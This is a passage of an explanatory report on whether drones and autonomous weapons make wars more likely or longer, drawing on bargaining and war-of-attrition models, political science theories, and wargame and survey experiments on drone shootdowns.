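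Learning which side is stronger may not end a war that began over a commitment problem. Fearon notes that when the problem is purely one of commitment, the fighting stops only when one side defeats the other or something from outside makes an agreement enforceable. From January 1943 the Allies demanded Germany's unconditional surrender, largely because they did not believe Hitler would keep any agreement. By the end of that year, few people on either side could have doubted that the Allies were stronger, but the war in Europe lasted until May 1945.

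Two books develop this point. In *How Wars End* (2009), Dan Reiter argues that a government that does not trust its enemy to keep a peace may pursue total victory even after discouraging defeats, as Britain did in 1940. In *Logics of War* (2013), Alex Weisiger attributes the longest and most destructive wars mainly to commitment problems, and argues that wars over disagreements about strength tend to end sooner because fighting settles the disagreement.

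This cannot be the whole explanation for long wars, because most wars between states end in a negotiated settlement. One possible reason, modeled by Leventoğlu and Slantchev, is that war can destroy so much that striking first is no longer worthwhile, so the two sides can trust each other to keep the peace. Forces that factories can replace within weeks would make that trust less likely, because neither side could count on the other staying weak.

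Fearon argued that private information and commitment problems are essentially the only reasons rational states go to war. Slantchev (2003), in *The Power to Hurt*, showed that fully informed states can engage in costly fighting even under assumptions that favour peace, so there may be other reasons.

### A war of attrition

The war of attrition is a simpler model in which the two sides cannot divide the prize, as they could in the earlier models. Each side waits for the other to give up. Suppose the prize is worth V to each side, and each loses k for every month of fighting. The first to quit gets nothing, and the other gets the prize.

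If each side knew exactly when the other would quit, one of them would not bother to fight. There is also a solution in which both fight and neither can predict when the other will stop. Let h be the chance per month that the enemy gives up. Staying for another month brings an expected gain of h × V and costs k. A side is willing both to stay and to quit only if the two are equal, so

h = k/V

Both sides give up at this rate, and the war ends when either does. The chance of its ending in a given month is therefore 2k/V, and its expected length is

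V/(2k)

Each side pays k a month for an expected V/(2k) months, so its expected spending is k × V/(2k) = V/2, regardless of the monthly cost.

If the prize is worth 100 and fighting costs each side 10 a month, the war lasts five months on average and each side spends 50. If machines cut the cost to 2 a month, the war lasts 25 months on average and each side still spends 50. Each side has an even chance of winning the prize, so its expected gain is also 50, and the war uses up all of it.

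The cost k includes soldiers' lives as well as money. If machines reduced deaths and spending in the same proportion, as many soldiers would die over 25 months as had died over five. If machines prevented nearly all the deaths but did not reduce spending, the governments would lose as much value in money alone over 25 months as they had lost in lives and money together over five. People whose losses neither government counts in k would be worse off. If the war killed 300 civilians a month regardless of k, it would kill 1,500 over five months and 7,500 over 25.

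These results depend on the two sides valuing the prize equally, bearing the same costs and knowing all this about each other. The model also assumes that both sides can bear these costs indefinitely, that they cannot share the prize, and that neither can defeat the other in battle. It therefore fits a stalemate over something neither side will divide, but fits a mobile campaign badly.

Limited stocks change the result if both sides can see them. Suppose everyone knows that B will run out of shells after 12 months and that A can go on for longer. In the twelfth month A would hold on, since victory is so close, and B would gain nothing by fighting. B would therefore quit in the eleventh month. But A can foresee that too, so it would hold on through the eleventh. The same reasoning carries back to the start, and B gives up without fighting. Governments hide their stocks and hope for resupply,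 as Israel did in 1973, so this reasoning rarely holds exactly. But if machines and factories made stocks practically unlimited, even this reason to quit early would disappear.

Cheaper fighting narrows the bargaining range only if it reduces the expected cost of the whole war. If both governments foresee a war of attrition, each expects to spend V/2 whether a month costs 10 or 2, so the range does not narrow. The danger is greater if they wrongly expect a cheap war to be short.

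### Quicker victories and costlier defences

Neither model includes the possibility that better supply helps an army win outright. We can add this to the war of attrition by supposing that there is a chance m each month of a decisive victory, which either side is equally likely to win. A side that stays now gains an extra m × V/2 a month on average, so the enemy's quitting rate falls to k/V − m/2. The total chance that the war ends in a month is twice this rate plus m, which is still 2k/V, because the fall in both sides' quitting rates exactly offsets the added chance of a decisive victory.

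This holds only while m is below 2k/V. Above that, victory is likely enough that neither side quits, and the war lasts 1/m months on average. The expected length is therefore the shorter of V/(2k) and 1/m. At a cost of 2 a month, the war lasts 25 months if the chance of a decisive victory is 4 per cent a month or less, and 10 months if the chance is 10 per cent. At a cost of 10 a month, it lasts five months in either case. Trucks that can keep an offensive going might shorten a cheap war considerably, while robots that only help soldiers hold a trench would not.

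One side's cheap weapons may also raise the other's costs. Slantchev quotes the political scientist Harrison Wagner's view that the main use of force in bargaining is to make disagreement more expensive for the enemy. In the earlier example of disagreement, suppose that drones cut A's cost from 0.20 to 0.05 but do so much damage that B's rises from 0.15 to 0.30. A then accepts no less than 0.55, and B concedes up to 0.75. The range is as wide as before, but A gets more. If both sides have such drones, each may lose as much to the enemy's drones as it saves with its own. A monthly cost that fell from 10 to 2 would return to 10 if enemy drones added 8 in damage, and the war would again last five months.

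Fearon also models each country as a single decision-maker, so his model leaves out leaders who gain from a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses. He thought such cases were very important in practice.

### Who gains the technology, and which cost falls

The predictions depend on which country benefits and on what becomes cheaper.

| Change | Outbreak of war | Length of war |
|---|---|---|
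| Fighting becomes cheaper for both sides | More likely if they disagree about their strength | Longer if neither can win outright |
| Fighting becomes cheaper only for the side making demands | More likely, because it asks for more | Short if the other side gives in |
| Fighting becomes cheaper only for the side resisting them | Less likely, because the other side asks for less | Short if the other side gives up |
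| One side's costs fall and the other's rise | Little change, but better terms for the first | Short if the second gives in |
| Both sides can supply an offensive for longer | More likely if it pays to strike first | Shorter if decisive victories become common |

The prediction about a war's length is least certain when only one side's costs fall. If fighting costs A 2 a month and B 10, the war-of-attrition model still has a solution in which both fight. The war lasts just over eight months on average, but A wins only one time in six despite its lower costs. This strange result arises because each side's rate of quitting has to offset the other's costs, so A has to quit at a higher rate than B. It seems more realistic that B would recognise its disadvantage and give up early, though it might not if it were fighting for its survival or expected to get the same machines within a year.

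The cost of starting a war also has a different effect from the monthly cost of continuing it. If a government can send machines without first mobilising an army, starting a war costs less, and the government may start more of them. Once a war has begun, the starting cost has already been spent, so only the monthly cost affects how long each side can bear to continue. Machines that are cheap to send but expensive to replace could therefore lead to more wars without making them longer.

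A government may also use cheaper weapons to fight harder instead of longer. If a drone is as effective as a shell at a fifth of the price, the government can fire as much as before for 2 a month, or five times as much for 10. Spending 2 a month lengthens a war of attrition from five months to 25, while spending 10 leaves it at five months and is a vertical escalation. The simple model cannot predict which a government will choose, because the monthly cost is one of its inputs. A side that thinks more firepower could bring a decisive victory has reason to escalate, and its enemy may then have to do the same.

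## Theories of war fought by machines

In these models, machines matter only because they change what a country loses by fighting. Several researchers argue that machines would also change what enemies learn from a battle and whom they choose to attack. No two countries have yet fought a war without soldiers, so the arguments rest on logic and on comparisons with bombing campaigns, guerrilla wars and the mass armies of the past.

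### What a lost robot reveals

The political scientist Erik Gartzke distinguishes two purposes of violence. In conquest, a government takes the land or property it wants. In coercion, it hurts the enemy until the enemy agrees to something only the enemy can grant, such as a change of policy. In both cases, armies have always exposed their own people to harm. Tanks, artillery and aircraft reduced the number exposed, but armies still needed human judgement at the front. Remote control and automation weaken that need.

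He illustrates the consequences with an episode of *Star Trek* in which two planets fight a war by computer. The computer calculates where each attack would have landed, and the citizens it counts as dead walk into disintegration booths. Such a war would show how much each planet was willing to suffer, but not which would win a real war. A war between robot armies would instead test whose weapons and commanders were better, and reveal little about how much either side would suffer to get its way.

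Sending robots reveals little about a government's commitment because their loss is limited and fairly predictable. Suppose a government sends 1,000 robots worth $50,000 each and loses them all, for a total of $50 million. Its enemy does not know whether the government is committed and willing to lose $2 billion in total, or half-hearted and willing to lose only $100 million. Either kind would accept this loss, so the enemy learns nothing from it. If the battle had cost $300 million in lives and equipment, only a committed government would have fought on.

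Small losses do reveal a government's resolve if they continue. The half-hearted government gives up after two months if it loses $50 million a month, but can last 20 months if it loses $5 million. Gartzke accepts that any costly act can show resolve, as long as the machines are worth something to their owner. His argument therefore implies that enemies would learn each other's resolve slowly, which is one reason he expects such wars to drag on. He also expects governments to use force more often and at lower intensity, until small clashes between rivals become almost continuous. Leaders might treat these clashes as a game of chicken, in which one side usually backs down but occasionally neither does.

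### When only one side has machines

Gartzke counts the American drone campaigns in Pakistan and Yemen as early cases of war in which only one side has remote weapons. A government with such weapons can start or widen a conflict without much political support. But by sending machines, it shows that it wants to avoid casualties, and perhaps that it would not have fought if it had needed to send soldiers.

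A side fighting against machines gains little by destroying them, since their owner will replace them. With few enemy soldiers to attack, it can give in, hide and try to outlast its enemy, or attack people away from the battlefield, including leaders, supply workers, allies and civilians. Gartzke expects determined opponents to choose the last two options, so these wars would last longer and kill more civilians.

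Gartzke qualifies this prediction heavily. An opponent that cares little about the dispute will make concessions, and one that refuses to attack civilians must do so too. A strong state willing to conquer can still win quickly, as the United States did in its initial invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq. Destroying machines may even be enough to win if their owner was barely committed. He therefore expects machines to bring peace to some places and fighting to others that strong states previously thought were not worth the trouble.

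His example of a weak opponent succeeding is the battle in Mogadishu that led to the American withdrawal from Somalia. But the Americans who died there were soldiers, so the case shows that military casualties can end an intervention in which a government has little at stake. Attacks on civilians may instead make a government more willing to fight. The United States responded to the attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed nearly 3,000 people, by invading Afghanistan and staying for almost twenty years. A weak state facing robots may well be tempted to attack civilians, but doing so could strengthen its enemy's commitment to the war.

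### When both sides have machines

If two countries send robot armies against each other and one army destroys the other, the losing country still has its population, government and territory. It may accept modest terms if it does not care much about the dispute. Otherwise it can refuse and build more robots, and the winner then has to offer better terms or attack something else.

Gartzke argues that if each side can put a price on the other's machines, both can predict the losses of machines and should prefer a settlement. If they fight anyway, they must disagree about something else, such as how much the other side values what they are fighting over or how many deaths it would accept. Each side would learn little about these from a battle between robots, so he expects the fighting to move on to people.

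Factories would probably be the first targets in a war fought by machines. A country's military strength once depended heavily on the farms, homes and schools that produced its recruits, and Gartzke attributes ethnic cleansing and forced migration partly to efforts to weaken an enemy's population. If factories produced the army instead, a country would have less reason to drive out its enemy's people and more reason to bomb its enemy's industry. Robots might even staff the factories, so destroying them would kill few people. But a government that had lost its factories could still refuse to surrender, and Gartzke thinks that only human losses would make it give in over an important issue.

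Bombing campaigns offer mixed support for Gartzke's theory. In 1991 the American-led coalition bombed Iraq for more than five weeks without making Saddam Hussein withdraw his army from Kuwait, and ground troops then drove it out. But in 1999 Yugoslavia gave up control of Kosovo after NATO's air campaign. The bombing had spread to bridges, power supplies and factories, as Gartzke would expect, and it killed about 500 civilians. Yugoslavia had also lost Russia's diplomatic support and feared a ground invasion. Even so, it conceded without losing as many people as he thinks necessary.

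His main historical example is the bombing of cities in the Second World War. Britain and the United States built heavy bombers partly to avoid another war in the trenches. When their crews could not hit factories reliably, both countries turned to methods that killed civilians in huge numbers. The case shows how leaders who planned a limited war can abandon the limits when the plan fails. It is weaker evidence about wars in which weapons are accurate and soldiers are scarce, because the crews' equipment was inaccurate and there were plenty of enemy soldiers to attack.

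Gartzke also argues that a technologically superior side is more likely to end a dispute for good if many people die. He contrasts the much bloodier Iran–Iraq War with the short wars between Israel and its neighbours, and between India and Pakistan, which left the underlying disputes unresolved. The Iran–Iraq War is a poor example of a decisive result, since it killed hundreds of thousands of people and left the border roughly where it had been.

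The greatest difficulty comes from another of his predictions, that cheap ground robots will make military occupation practical again because patrolling a hostile population has always taken a great many soldiers. If so, the winner of a robot battle might not need the loser's consent, and the battle would be indecisive only if the loser could rebuild before the winner exploited its victory. Suppose the loser has lost all 10,000 of its robots and can build 1,000 a month. It would need ten months to replace them, but a winner that could cross the border within one month would meet only 1,000.

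Robot armies could also become too valuable to risk. Gartzke compares them to the British and German battle fleets of the First World War, which spent most of the war in port because neither government would risk losing its fleet. Such armies might deter war altogether, or governments might send people to fight instead.

### Can a cheap threat be believed?

Sterbenz and Trager (2019), in *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats*, reach a different conclusion about strong states that threaten weak ones. Let p be the strong state's chance of winning a war, v the value it puts on the disputed issue and c its cost of fighting. It is willing to carry out its threat if

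pv − c > 0

The weak state does not know v, so it cannot be sure whether the threat is a bluff. Traditionally, a government could prove that it meant a threat by accepting a loss or risk that a bluffer would not accept. It could mobilise an army, which costs money whatever happens next, or commit itself in public, so that backing down would damage its reputation.

When war costs less, a threat is easier to believe even before the government has done anything to prove it. Suppose the strong state's chance of winning, p, is 0.8, and the value it places on winning, v, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. If war costs it 60, it will fight only if v is above 75, so a threat has a 25 per cent chance of being genuine. If machines cut the cost to 8, it will fight whenever v is above 10, and the chance rises to 90 per cent. The signal needed to rule out a bluff also costs less. A bluffer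 who expects the other side to concede would accept any cost up to v to send the signal, so it has to cost 75 in the first case and 10 in the second.

Using machines also removes some of the ways a state can signal resolve. One is the tripwire force, a small body of troops stationed where an attack would kill them and so almost oblige their government to respond. Such a force would look absurdly expensive in a dispute that drones could handle. Private diplomacy also becomes less convincing. Demands are believable partly because making them carries risks, such as driving the other side to find allies or arm itself. A very powerful state runs little risk by making demands, a problem that the political scientist Todd Sechser called "Goliath's curse".

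Sterbenz and Trager think reputation will matter more and will sometimes cause wars. A government that relies on its reputation may fight over something it would otherwise have let go, and the government it threatens may resist for the same reason. They also expect strong states to start threatening others over minor issues that were not previously worth a war.

Under these theories, war between states of similar strength would change much less. The main harm these states risk in war is the damage an enemy can do to their cities, which having drones does not prevent. Sending cheap machines towards a nuclear power would not show that a government was willing to risk a nuclear war. Putting soldiers in danger would become a stronger signal of that willingness because governments would rarely need to do it.

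Sterbenz and Trager's article appeared eight months before Gartzke's and does not discuss it. Both articles hold that sending cheap machines is weak evidence of resolve when the enemy is strong, but they disagree about weak enemies. Gartzke argues that a weak enemy will doubt the commitment of a strong state that sends only machines. Sterbenz and Trager think the enemy will believe the state's threat because machines are so cheap to send.

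Much of the disagreement between these theories comes from different assumptions about whether the weak state can hit back. Suppose the strong state values an issue at 10, has a 90 per cent chance of winning and would lose machines worth 2. Fighting is worth 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7, so its threat to fight is believable. If the weak state could also carry out terrorist attacks that did damage worth 8, fighting would be worth −1, and the threat would look like a bluff. Sterbenz and Trager define an unequal relationship as one in which the weak state cannot do serious damage, while Gartzke assumes that a determined opponent will find a way to do it.

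The two articles also deal with different threats. A government may convince its enemies that it will start bombing without convincing them that it will still be bombing in ten years. Sterbenz and Trager cite a count of 568 American drone strikes between 2002 and 2015 in which no pilot died. By 2015, few militants in Pakistan can have doubted that the United States would strike again. But in Afghanistan, the Taliban outlasted both American drones and American troops.

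### A confrontation over a third country

Major powers often threaten each other over a third country or territory, as the United States and China do over Taiwan. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?*, a doctoral dissertation submitted in August 2023 and published in July 2026, uses game theory to model such a confrontation. It finds that autonomous weapons could make war more likely by improving an attacker's prospects of success, reducing the economic cost of war or increasing the political benefits of fighting. None of these effects is certain, and each would give America's competitors only slightly more incentive to attack.

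A simple example, separate from the dissertation's model, shows how a marginal change can affect the decision to attack. Suppose an attacker values the third country at 50, has a 60 per cent chance of taking it and expects the war to cost 35. Attacking is worth 30 − 35 = −5, so it does not attack. Raising its chance of success to 75 per cent would make an attack worth 2.5. Cutting the cost to 25 would instead make it worth 5, as would a political gain of 10 from fighting. If the defender's own machines brought the attacker's chance of success back down to 60 per cent, the incentive created by the higher chance would disappear.

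The dissertation advises the United States to use technology to improve its chances of winning and to lower the cost of mobilising, rather than to reduce the economic cost of fighting. This would make its commitment to the third country more credible and so help to deter an attack. The emphasis on mobilisation may be because a government pays for it even if deterrence works. Suppose the United States values the third country's independence at 30, and mobilising would be enough to prevent an attack. The United States will not mobilise if doing so costs 35, but it will if the cost is 10, and then there is no war to pay for.

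This advice is hard to reconcile with Sterbenz and Trager's argument that between strong states, a cheap mobilisation shows little resolve. The advice makes more sense if the attacker fears what the force can do, rather than the American resolve shown by sending it. Machines that could reach the third country in days might stop an invasion even if their arrival showed nothing about how long the United States would fight.

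The RAND dissertation also included a survey in Russia. Robotic technology had no statistically significant effect on public support for a military intervention in the scenario tested, and moral arguments had the largest influence. This is some evidence against the idea that sparing soldiers makes the public more willing to support war. However, the survey could have missed a modest effect, and people in Russia may be careful about discussing war with a pollster. The survey also doesn't show whether robots would embolden Russia's leaders, who may care about losses for other reasons, such as a shortage of recruits.

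### The case that machines make war too easy

In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024), Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues make the broadest case for alarm. The position paper, written mainly for AI researchers, draws on existing literature and presents no new test. They assume for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons obey basic military ethics and kill no more civilians than soldiers would. Even then, they argue, replacing soldiers would make war politically easier. Strong states would face less opposition at home when they attacked weak ones, and rivals of similar strength would get into more small conflicts that could grow into large ones.

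Better engineering would not solve this problem, because more capable weapons can replace more soldiers. Whether the result would be worse overall depends on the number of wars as well as the deaths in each. If machines cut the deaths per war by 60 per cent, total deaths would rise only if there were more than two and a half times as many wars. Nobody has good estimates of either figure.

They also worry that, with few soldiers or journalists at the scene, governments could hide failures and war crimes, and leaders might overestimate their own weapons. In bargaining terms, such overconfidence makes the two sides' estimates of how a war would go diverge, while lower losses from fighting narrow the range of settlements both would accept.

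Their main remedy is to keep people on the battlefield. Governments would not field combat units made up entirely of autonomous machines, and manufacturers would not design weapons to operate without friendly troops nearby. This would preserve the political limit on war, but partly by leaving soldiers in danger when machines could replace them. Most governments would find that hard to defend to the soldiers' families, and a country that followed the rule could suffer more casualties than an enemy that ignored it.

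Wood (2022), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Force Short of War*, argues that autonomous weapons can serve as an alternative to war and can make other states less likely to start one. A government might bomb a single target with drones where it would once have invaded, and it may feel less need to retaliate for a lost drone than for a dead pilot. A drone strike reduces violence if the government would otherwise have invaded, but it is an additional use of force if the government would otherwise have done nothing.

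A study from an Indian military think tank, CLAWS (2026), argues, like the pessimists, that lethal autonomous weapons push states towards escalation by making them more willing to take risks, hiding intentions and speeding up decisions. The study uses a scenario exercise and two methods from game theory, including the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each side does better by choosing the hostile option whatever the other does, so both choose it and end up worse off than if neither had. The game shows how two governments could get stuck in an escalation that neither wants, but it assumes the incentives that produce this result. If each government would rather hold back as long as its rival does, mutual restraint can last.

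Darrel Moellendorf argues that a government must end a war when the moral costs of continuing would be out of proportion to its aims. In *The Challenge of Autonomous Weapons for War Termination*, the philosopher Lisa Tragbar argues that if machines made war "clean", the moral costs would no longer rise as the fighting went on, and a war could continue for as long as the machines' owners could pay for them. Perhaps only rich states could fight this way. The argument holds only to the extent that the war is clean. If civilians or enemy soldiers are still dying, Moellendorf's test still gives a reason to stop, although a government that counts only its own dead may not recognize that reason.

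### Why people might return to the battlefield

In his 2025 historical essay *Ghost in the Machine*, Ferguson disputes the assumption that future wars will need few people. He agrees that machines would make wars easier to start and harder to end. But he argues that when a country's existence is at stake and its enemy has similar technology, each side escalates in response to the other until both need large numbers of soldiers. He draws on the Greek historian Thucydides, whose Athenian envoys named fear, honour and interest as the motives of states.

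Suppose each side has robots with a combined strength of 100, and its factories are already working at full capacity. If one side adds infantry with a strength of 20, it has an advantage of 120 to 100, and the other must match it or risk defeat. In a war over a minor island, neither side might think the added strength worth the deaths, but a country fighting for survival probably would. If both sides add infantry, they could suffer heavy casualties without changing the balance between them.

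Ferguson uses the American debate over Indochina in 1954 to show the appeal of wars that need few soldiers. President Eisenhower was considering intervention to help the French garrison besieged at Dien Bien Phu. General Matthew Ridgway, the army's chief of staff, objected that Korea had just shown that air and naval power could not win a war alone. He sent experts to work out what a ground war would require, and by his own account their grim report helped persuade Eisenhower to stay out. If the president had believed that machines could do the soldiers' work, the report would have had less influence.

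Britain and the United States are now relying on machines while their armies shrink. The British Army fell from 109,600 soldiers in 2000 to 76,950 by early 2024. If Ferguson is right, a government could enter a war expecting to lose mostly equipment, then find that it needed soldiers it no longer had and would take many months to train. The prospect of casualties would have done little to restrain the government from fighting, and the country would suffer them anyway.

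He also expects attacks on civilians, partly for emotional reasons. In 1968 American soldiers killed hundreds of Vietnamese villagers at My Lai. Mines, booby traps and snipers had already killed four men in their company and wounded 38, and the soldiers had rarely seen an enemy they could fight. People under attack from machines might turn on civilians in the same way. Others might choose their targets more coldly. In July 2024 American and German intelligence agencies foiled a Russian plot to kill Armin Papperger, the head of a German company that makes weapons for Ukraine.

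Ferguson's historical wars took place when no machine could hold ground or search a building, which weakens his case. If robots could do these things better than people, an extra infantryman might add nothing, and a desperate government would put its population to work in factories instead. That has not happened in Ukraine, where both sides use enormous numbers of drones but still depend on hundreds of thousands of soldiers. This fits his argument better than it fits the idea of war without people.

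### Which assumptions matter

The arguments depend on different assumptions about how many soldiers machines replace, who has the machines and how cheap they are.

| Claim | Machines replace nearly all soldiers? | Only one side has them? | Machines are cheap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A side without machines turns to attacking civilians | Needed, or it could attack soldiers | Needed | They must be easy to replace |
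| The loser of a robot battle fights on | Needed, because heavy human losses might make it stop | Not needed | They must be quick to replace |
| A weak state believes a cheap threat | Not needed | Needed, and the weak state must be unable to hit back | Needed |
| A major power becomes readier to attack a third country | Not needed | Not needed, but the effect is stronger if the defender lags behind | Needed for one mechanism of three |
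| Governments start more small wars | Not needed | Not needed | They must save lives, even if they cost money |
| Large armies return when equals fight for survival | The claim fails if soldiers add nothing | The claim assumes both have them | Not needed |

No army is close to replacing nearly all its soldiers. Even the robot that held the Ukrainian intersection needed a crew nearby. RAND's *Russia's Asymmetric Response to 21st Century Strategic Competition* found that Russia's military wants machines to replace soldiers rather than assist them, but its efforts lagged behind those of the United States, Israel and China. As long as some soldiers remain within reach, an enemy can inflict military casualties without attacking civilians. Gartzke expects those soldiers to become especially attractive targets, and in Ukraine both armies hunt each other's drone pilots. His predictions about civilians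 apply fully only to a much more automated war.

A monopoly on these weapons would probably not last either. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that one swarm-capable American drone needs a computer that performs 100 trillion operations a second, while American export controls on chips began at 4,800 trillion. Countries that cannot buy the most advanced chips can therefore still build autonomous weapons. Cheap long-range drones also let weak states retaliate, so Sterbenz and Trager's argument about threats applies to fewer disputes. Iran was able to retaliate even against the United States in 2026.

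Weapons that save their owner's soldiers may still be expensive and slow to replace. The American war against Iran killed few Americans but cost tens of billions of dollars. Simmons-Edler and colleagues would expect a war with so few American casualties to be politically easier to start, even at that price. Gartzke's claim that the loser can rebuild and refuse to concede holds only if factories can replace the weapons quickly, which may be true of small drones but is not true of Patriot interceptors.

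## Experiments and wargames on drones and escalation

Several of these theories depend on how a government reacts when an enemy destroys its machines. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, tested this by asking people with military experience to plan a response to the loss of an American aircraft. He told some that it had a crew and others that it was a drone. Those who had lost a drone responded far more mildly. His other experiments suggest that enemies are much more willing to shoot at drones than at crewed aircraft, so drones could still cause more clashes overall.

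### Seven teams and one shootdown

Lin-Greenberg's *Game of Drones* (2019) describes seven wargames held at MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Harvard in autumn 2017. The 28 players formed seven teams, each acting as a planning staff at an American air operations centre, and had 30 minutes to agree on a recommendation. The scenario was a border dispute between two invented countries, Katunia and Dakastan. Dakastan was an American ally. A Katunian missile had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan, and the wreckage had fallen in Katunia. In four games the aircraft was a Predator drone. In the other three it was an MC-12, a small crewed aeroplane that does a similar job, and all four people aboard had died.

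None of the teams that lost a drone recommended a military strike. They proposed diplomatic protests, a condemnation at the United Nations, a higher state of alert or a show of force near the border. All three teams that lost a crew recommended attacks. One chose a single missile site, another chose military hangars, and the third planned to attack any Katunian forces that got in the way of recovering the bodies.

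Lin-Greenberg considered seven games too few for statistical inference and relied mainly on what the players said. Even so, the split is unlikely to be due to chance. If three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes whatever they had lost, random assignment would have put exactly those three in the crewed games only one time in 35. But the games cannot separate the effect of the crew's presence from the effect of the crew's deaths, because both changed together. The players were also American and mostly military, and a president would have thought more about voters and allies.

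### Less need to retaliate, and less anger

Lin-Greenberg expected milder responses to a lost drone for two reasons. First, governments retaliate to weaken the forces that attacked them, deter another attack and protect their reputation, and losing a cheap machine gives them less reason to do so. Second, deaths make people angry, and angry people want to punish the enemy and will take more risks to do it.

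The discussions only partly support the practical explanation. All three teams that lost a crew wanted to weaken Katunia's forces, and none of the drone teams did. One player called the Predator "a mostly disposable asset". But three of the four drone teams worried that a weak response would damage America's reputation, as did two of the three teams that lost a crew. The drone teams evidently felt they had to respond, but thought a response short of force would be enough.

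There were also signs of anger on teams that had lost a crew. An Army colonel on one of them said, "The gloves are off." Players who had lost a drone joked about it, and one suggested sending Katunia a bill. However, nobody spoke openly of revenge, and when Lin-Greenberg later surveyed officers about a similar incident, they explained their choices mostly in practical terms.

The dead crew also gave the players a reason to enter Katunia. Two of the three teams would have sent troops across the border to bring back the bodies, which one officer called "an automatic choice". Only one drone team considered recovering or destroying the wreckage, and only if it was easy. An uncrewed aircraft leaves no bodies or prisoners to recover, which removes a cause of escalation that has little to do with deterrence or revenge.

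### Does a pilot's survival make a difference?

Lin-Greenberg checked the games with a survey of 158 American officers, who chose one of five responses to a shootdown: no action, a diplomatic protest, economic sanctions, a show of force or a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

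*Remote Controlled Restraint*, Lin-Greenberg's (2019) doctoral dissertation, gives detailed results for an earlier sample of 78 officers and for 1,609 members of the American public. The aircraft was either a Global Hawk drone or a crewed U-2 spy plane. In the table, a military response means either a show of force or an airstrike. The figures for the public combine two versions of the survey, one with a militarily weak enemy and one with a strong enemy. The enemy's strength made much less difference than the type of aircraft.

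| What the enemy shot down | Officers: any military response | Officers: airstrike | Public: any military response | Public: airstrike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 37% | 21% | 20% | 8% |
| Crewed aircraft, pilot rescued | 53% | 32% | 36% | 16% |
| Crewed aircraft, pilot captured | 68% | 26% | 50% | 21% |
| Crewed aircraft, pilot killed | 81% | 57% | 47% | 27% |

The gap between losing a drone and losing a pilot's life is 44 percentage points among the officers and 27 among the public. The officers' figure is much less precise because each group had only about 20 officers, and the true gap could easily be anywhere from under 20 points to about 70.

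A pilot's death made the greatest difference to the officers' support for an airstrike. If the pilot survived, between a quarter and a third chose an airstrike, not many more than the fifth who chose one after the loss of a drone. In the wargames, however, none of the teams that lost a drone recommended a strike. Groups may usually outvote people who would bomb a missile site over a lost drone, but a president might be one of those people.

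### The shootdowns of 2015 and 2019

Lin-Greenberg compares the experiments with several real incidents. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace. Russia denied losing an aircraft and took no visible action. The next month Turkey shot down a Russian attack jet, and a pilot died. Russia then bombed Turkish-backed rebels and a supply convoy in Syria, sent a warship with long-range air defences to the Mediterranean, and imposed sanctions.

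The contrast fits the experiments, but the crew was not the only difference between the two incidents. The jet was the second Russian aircraft that Turkey had shot down in about six weeks, so Moscow may already have been less patient. Russia could also deny that the drone was its own, which it could not do with the jet after its pilot was killed, so deniability may explain some of its restraint over the drone. Even after losing the jet, Russia did not attack Turkey itself.

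In June 2019 Iran shot down an American Navy drone worth about $130 million. President Trump approved airstrikes and then called them off, saying the likely Iranian deaths would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The United States carried out a cyberattack instead. Trump said a person on board would have made "a big, big difference". Six months later, a rocket killed an American contractor in Iraq, and within days the United States had bombed an Iranian-backed militia and killed General Soleimani. The drone case supports Lin-Greenberg's argument, but it also shows that losing a drone can bring a government very close to a military strike.

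The wargames probably exaggerate how strongly governments respond when a crew is killed. When North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969 and killed 31 people, the United States assembled a large force but did not attack. Lin-Greenberg notes in his dissertation that the United States responded to most Cold War losses of crewed aircraft with strongly worded messages. If real leaders usually hold back even after a crew dies, the presence of a crew makes less difference than it did in the seven games.

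### More flights and more shootdowns

A mild reaction to losing a drone may not reduce the overall danger if governments use drones more often. In *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018), the political scientists James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke used survey experiments to study how drones affect Americans' support for military action. According to Lin-Greenberg's summary, they found that people are more likely to support sending drones than crewed forces. This suggests that drones lower the political barrier to using force, but someone who prefers a drone strike to a ground operation may still prefer to do neither. The RAND dissertation's survey in Russia found that robots had no clear effect on support for an intervention.

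People also seem more willing to shoot down drones than crewed aircraft. In another of Lin-Greenberg's experiments, officers considered a scenario in which an armed enemy aircraft approached a coalition base in the Middle East and ignored radio calls. Similar approaches had occurred five times that week. The officers had to name the strongest response they considered appropriate. When the aircraft was an Iranian-made Shahed 129 drone, 51 per cent said shooting it down, compared with 10 per cent when it was a crewed Su-25 attack jet. Among 303 members of the public, the figures were 36 and 9 per cent. Several participants said that destroying a drone would send a message without killing anyone.

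Combining the officers' answers from the two experiments gives a rough idea of the net effect. Suppose 100 drones and 100 crewed jets approach a base like this one. The defenders shoot down 51 drones and 10 jets. If the owners react to a lost drone and a dead pilot as the officers did in the earlier survey, they respond militarily to about 19 of the drone losses and 8 of the jet losses. About 11 of the responses to drone losses and 6 of the responses to jet losses are airstrikes.

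On these figures, a drone flight is about twice as likely as a crewed flight to lead to a military response, even though the loss of a drone is less than half as likely to lead to one as the loss of a crewed aircraft. The calculation is crude because it combines two small surveys with different scenarios, and officers who consider a shootdown appropriate might not order one. It also leaves out the ten dead pilots, and responses to their deaths might well be harder to stop. But it shows that clashes can become more frequent even when states are less likely to retaliate for each shootdown.

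In *The Remote Revolution* (2025), Lin-Greenberg argues that drones lead governments to use force more often, but that the resulting confrontations are less likely to escalate. Besides the experiments, the book draws on the history of American reconnaissance in the Cold War and of Israeli operations against Iran and its allies. It also adds two reasons for restraint to his account of retaliation. Drones collect intelligence that can prevent a more serious conflict, and an attack by a drone may offend the target's honour less than an attack by a crewed aircraft. He told MIT News that leaders are becoming willing to use force in more situations, though "these confrontations are not necessarily escalating".

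In a review of the book, Alnajar objects that Lin-Greenberg studies one incident at a time and then gives advice about whole conflicts. Lin-Greenberg never combines "more frequent" and "less escalatory" into a judgement about total violence. The book's systematic case studies also end in May 2022, before most of Russia's drone bombardment of Ukrainian cities. Lin-Greenberg concedes that drones narrow the bargaining range, so a government could respond calmly to every lost drone and still find the underlying dispute harder to settle.

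### Games in which the enemy can respond

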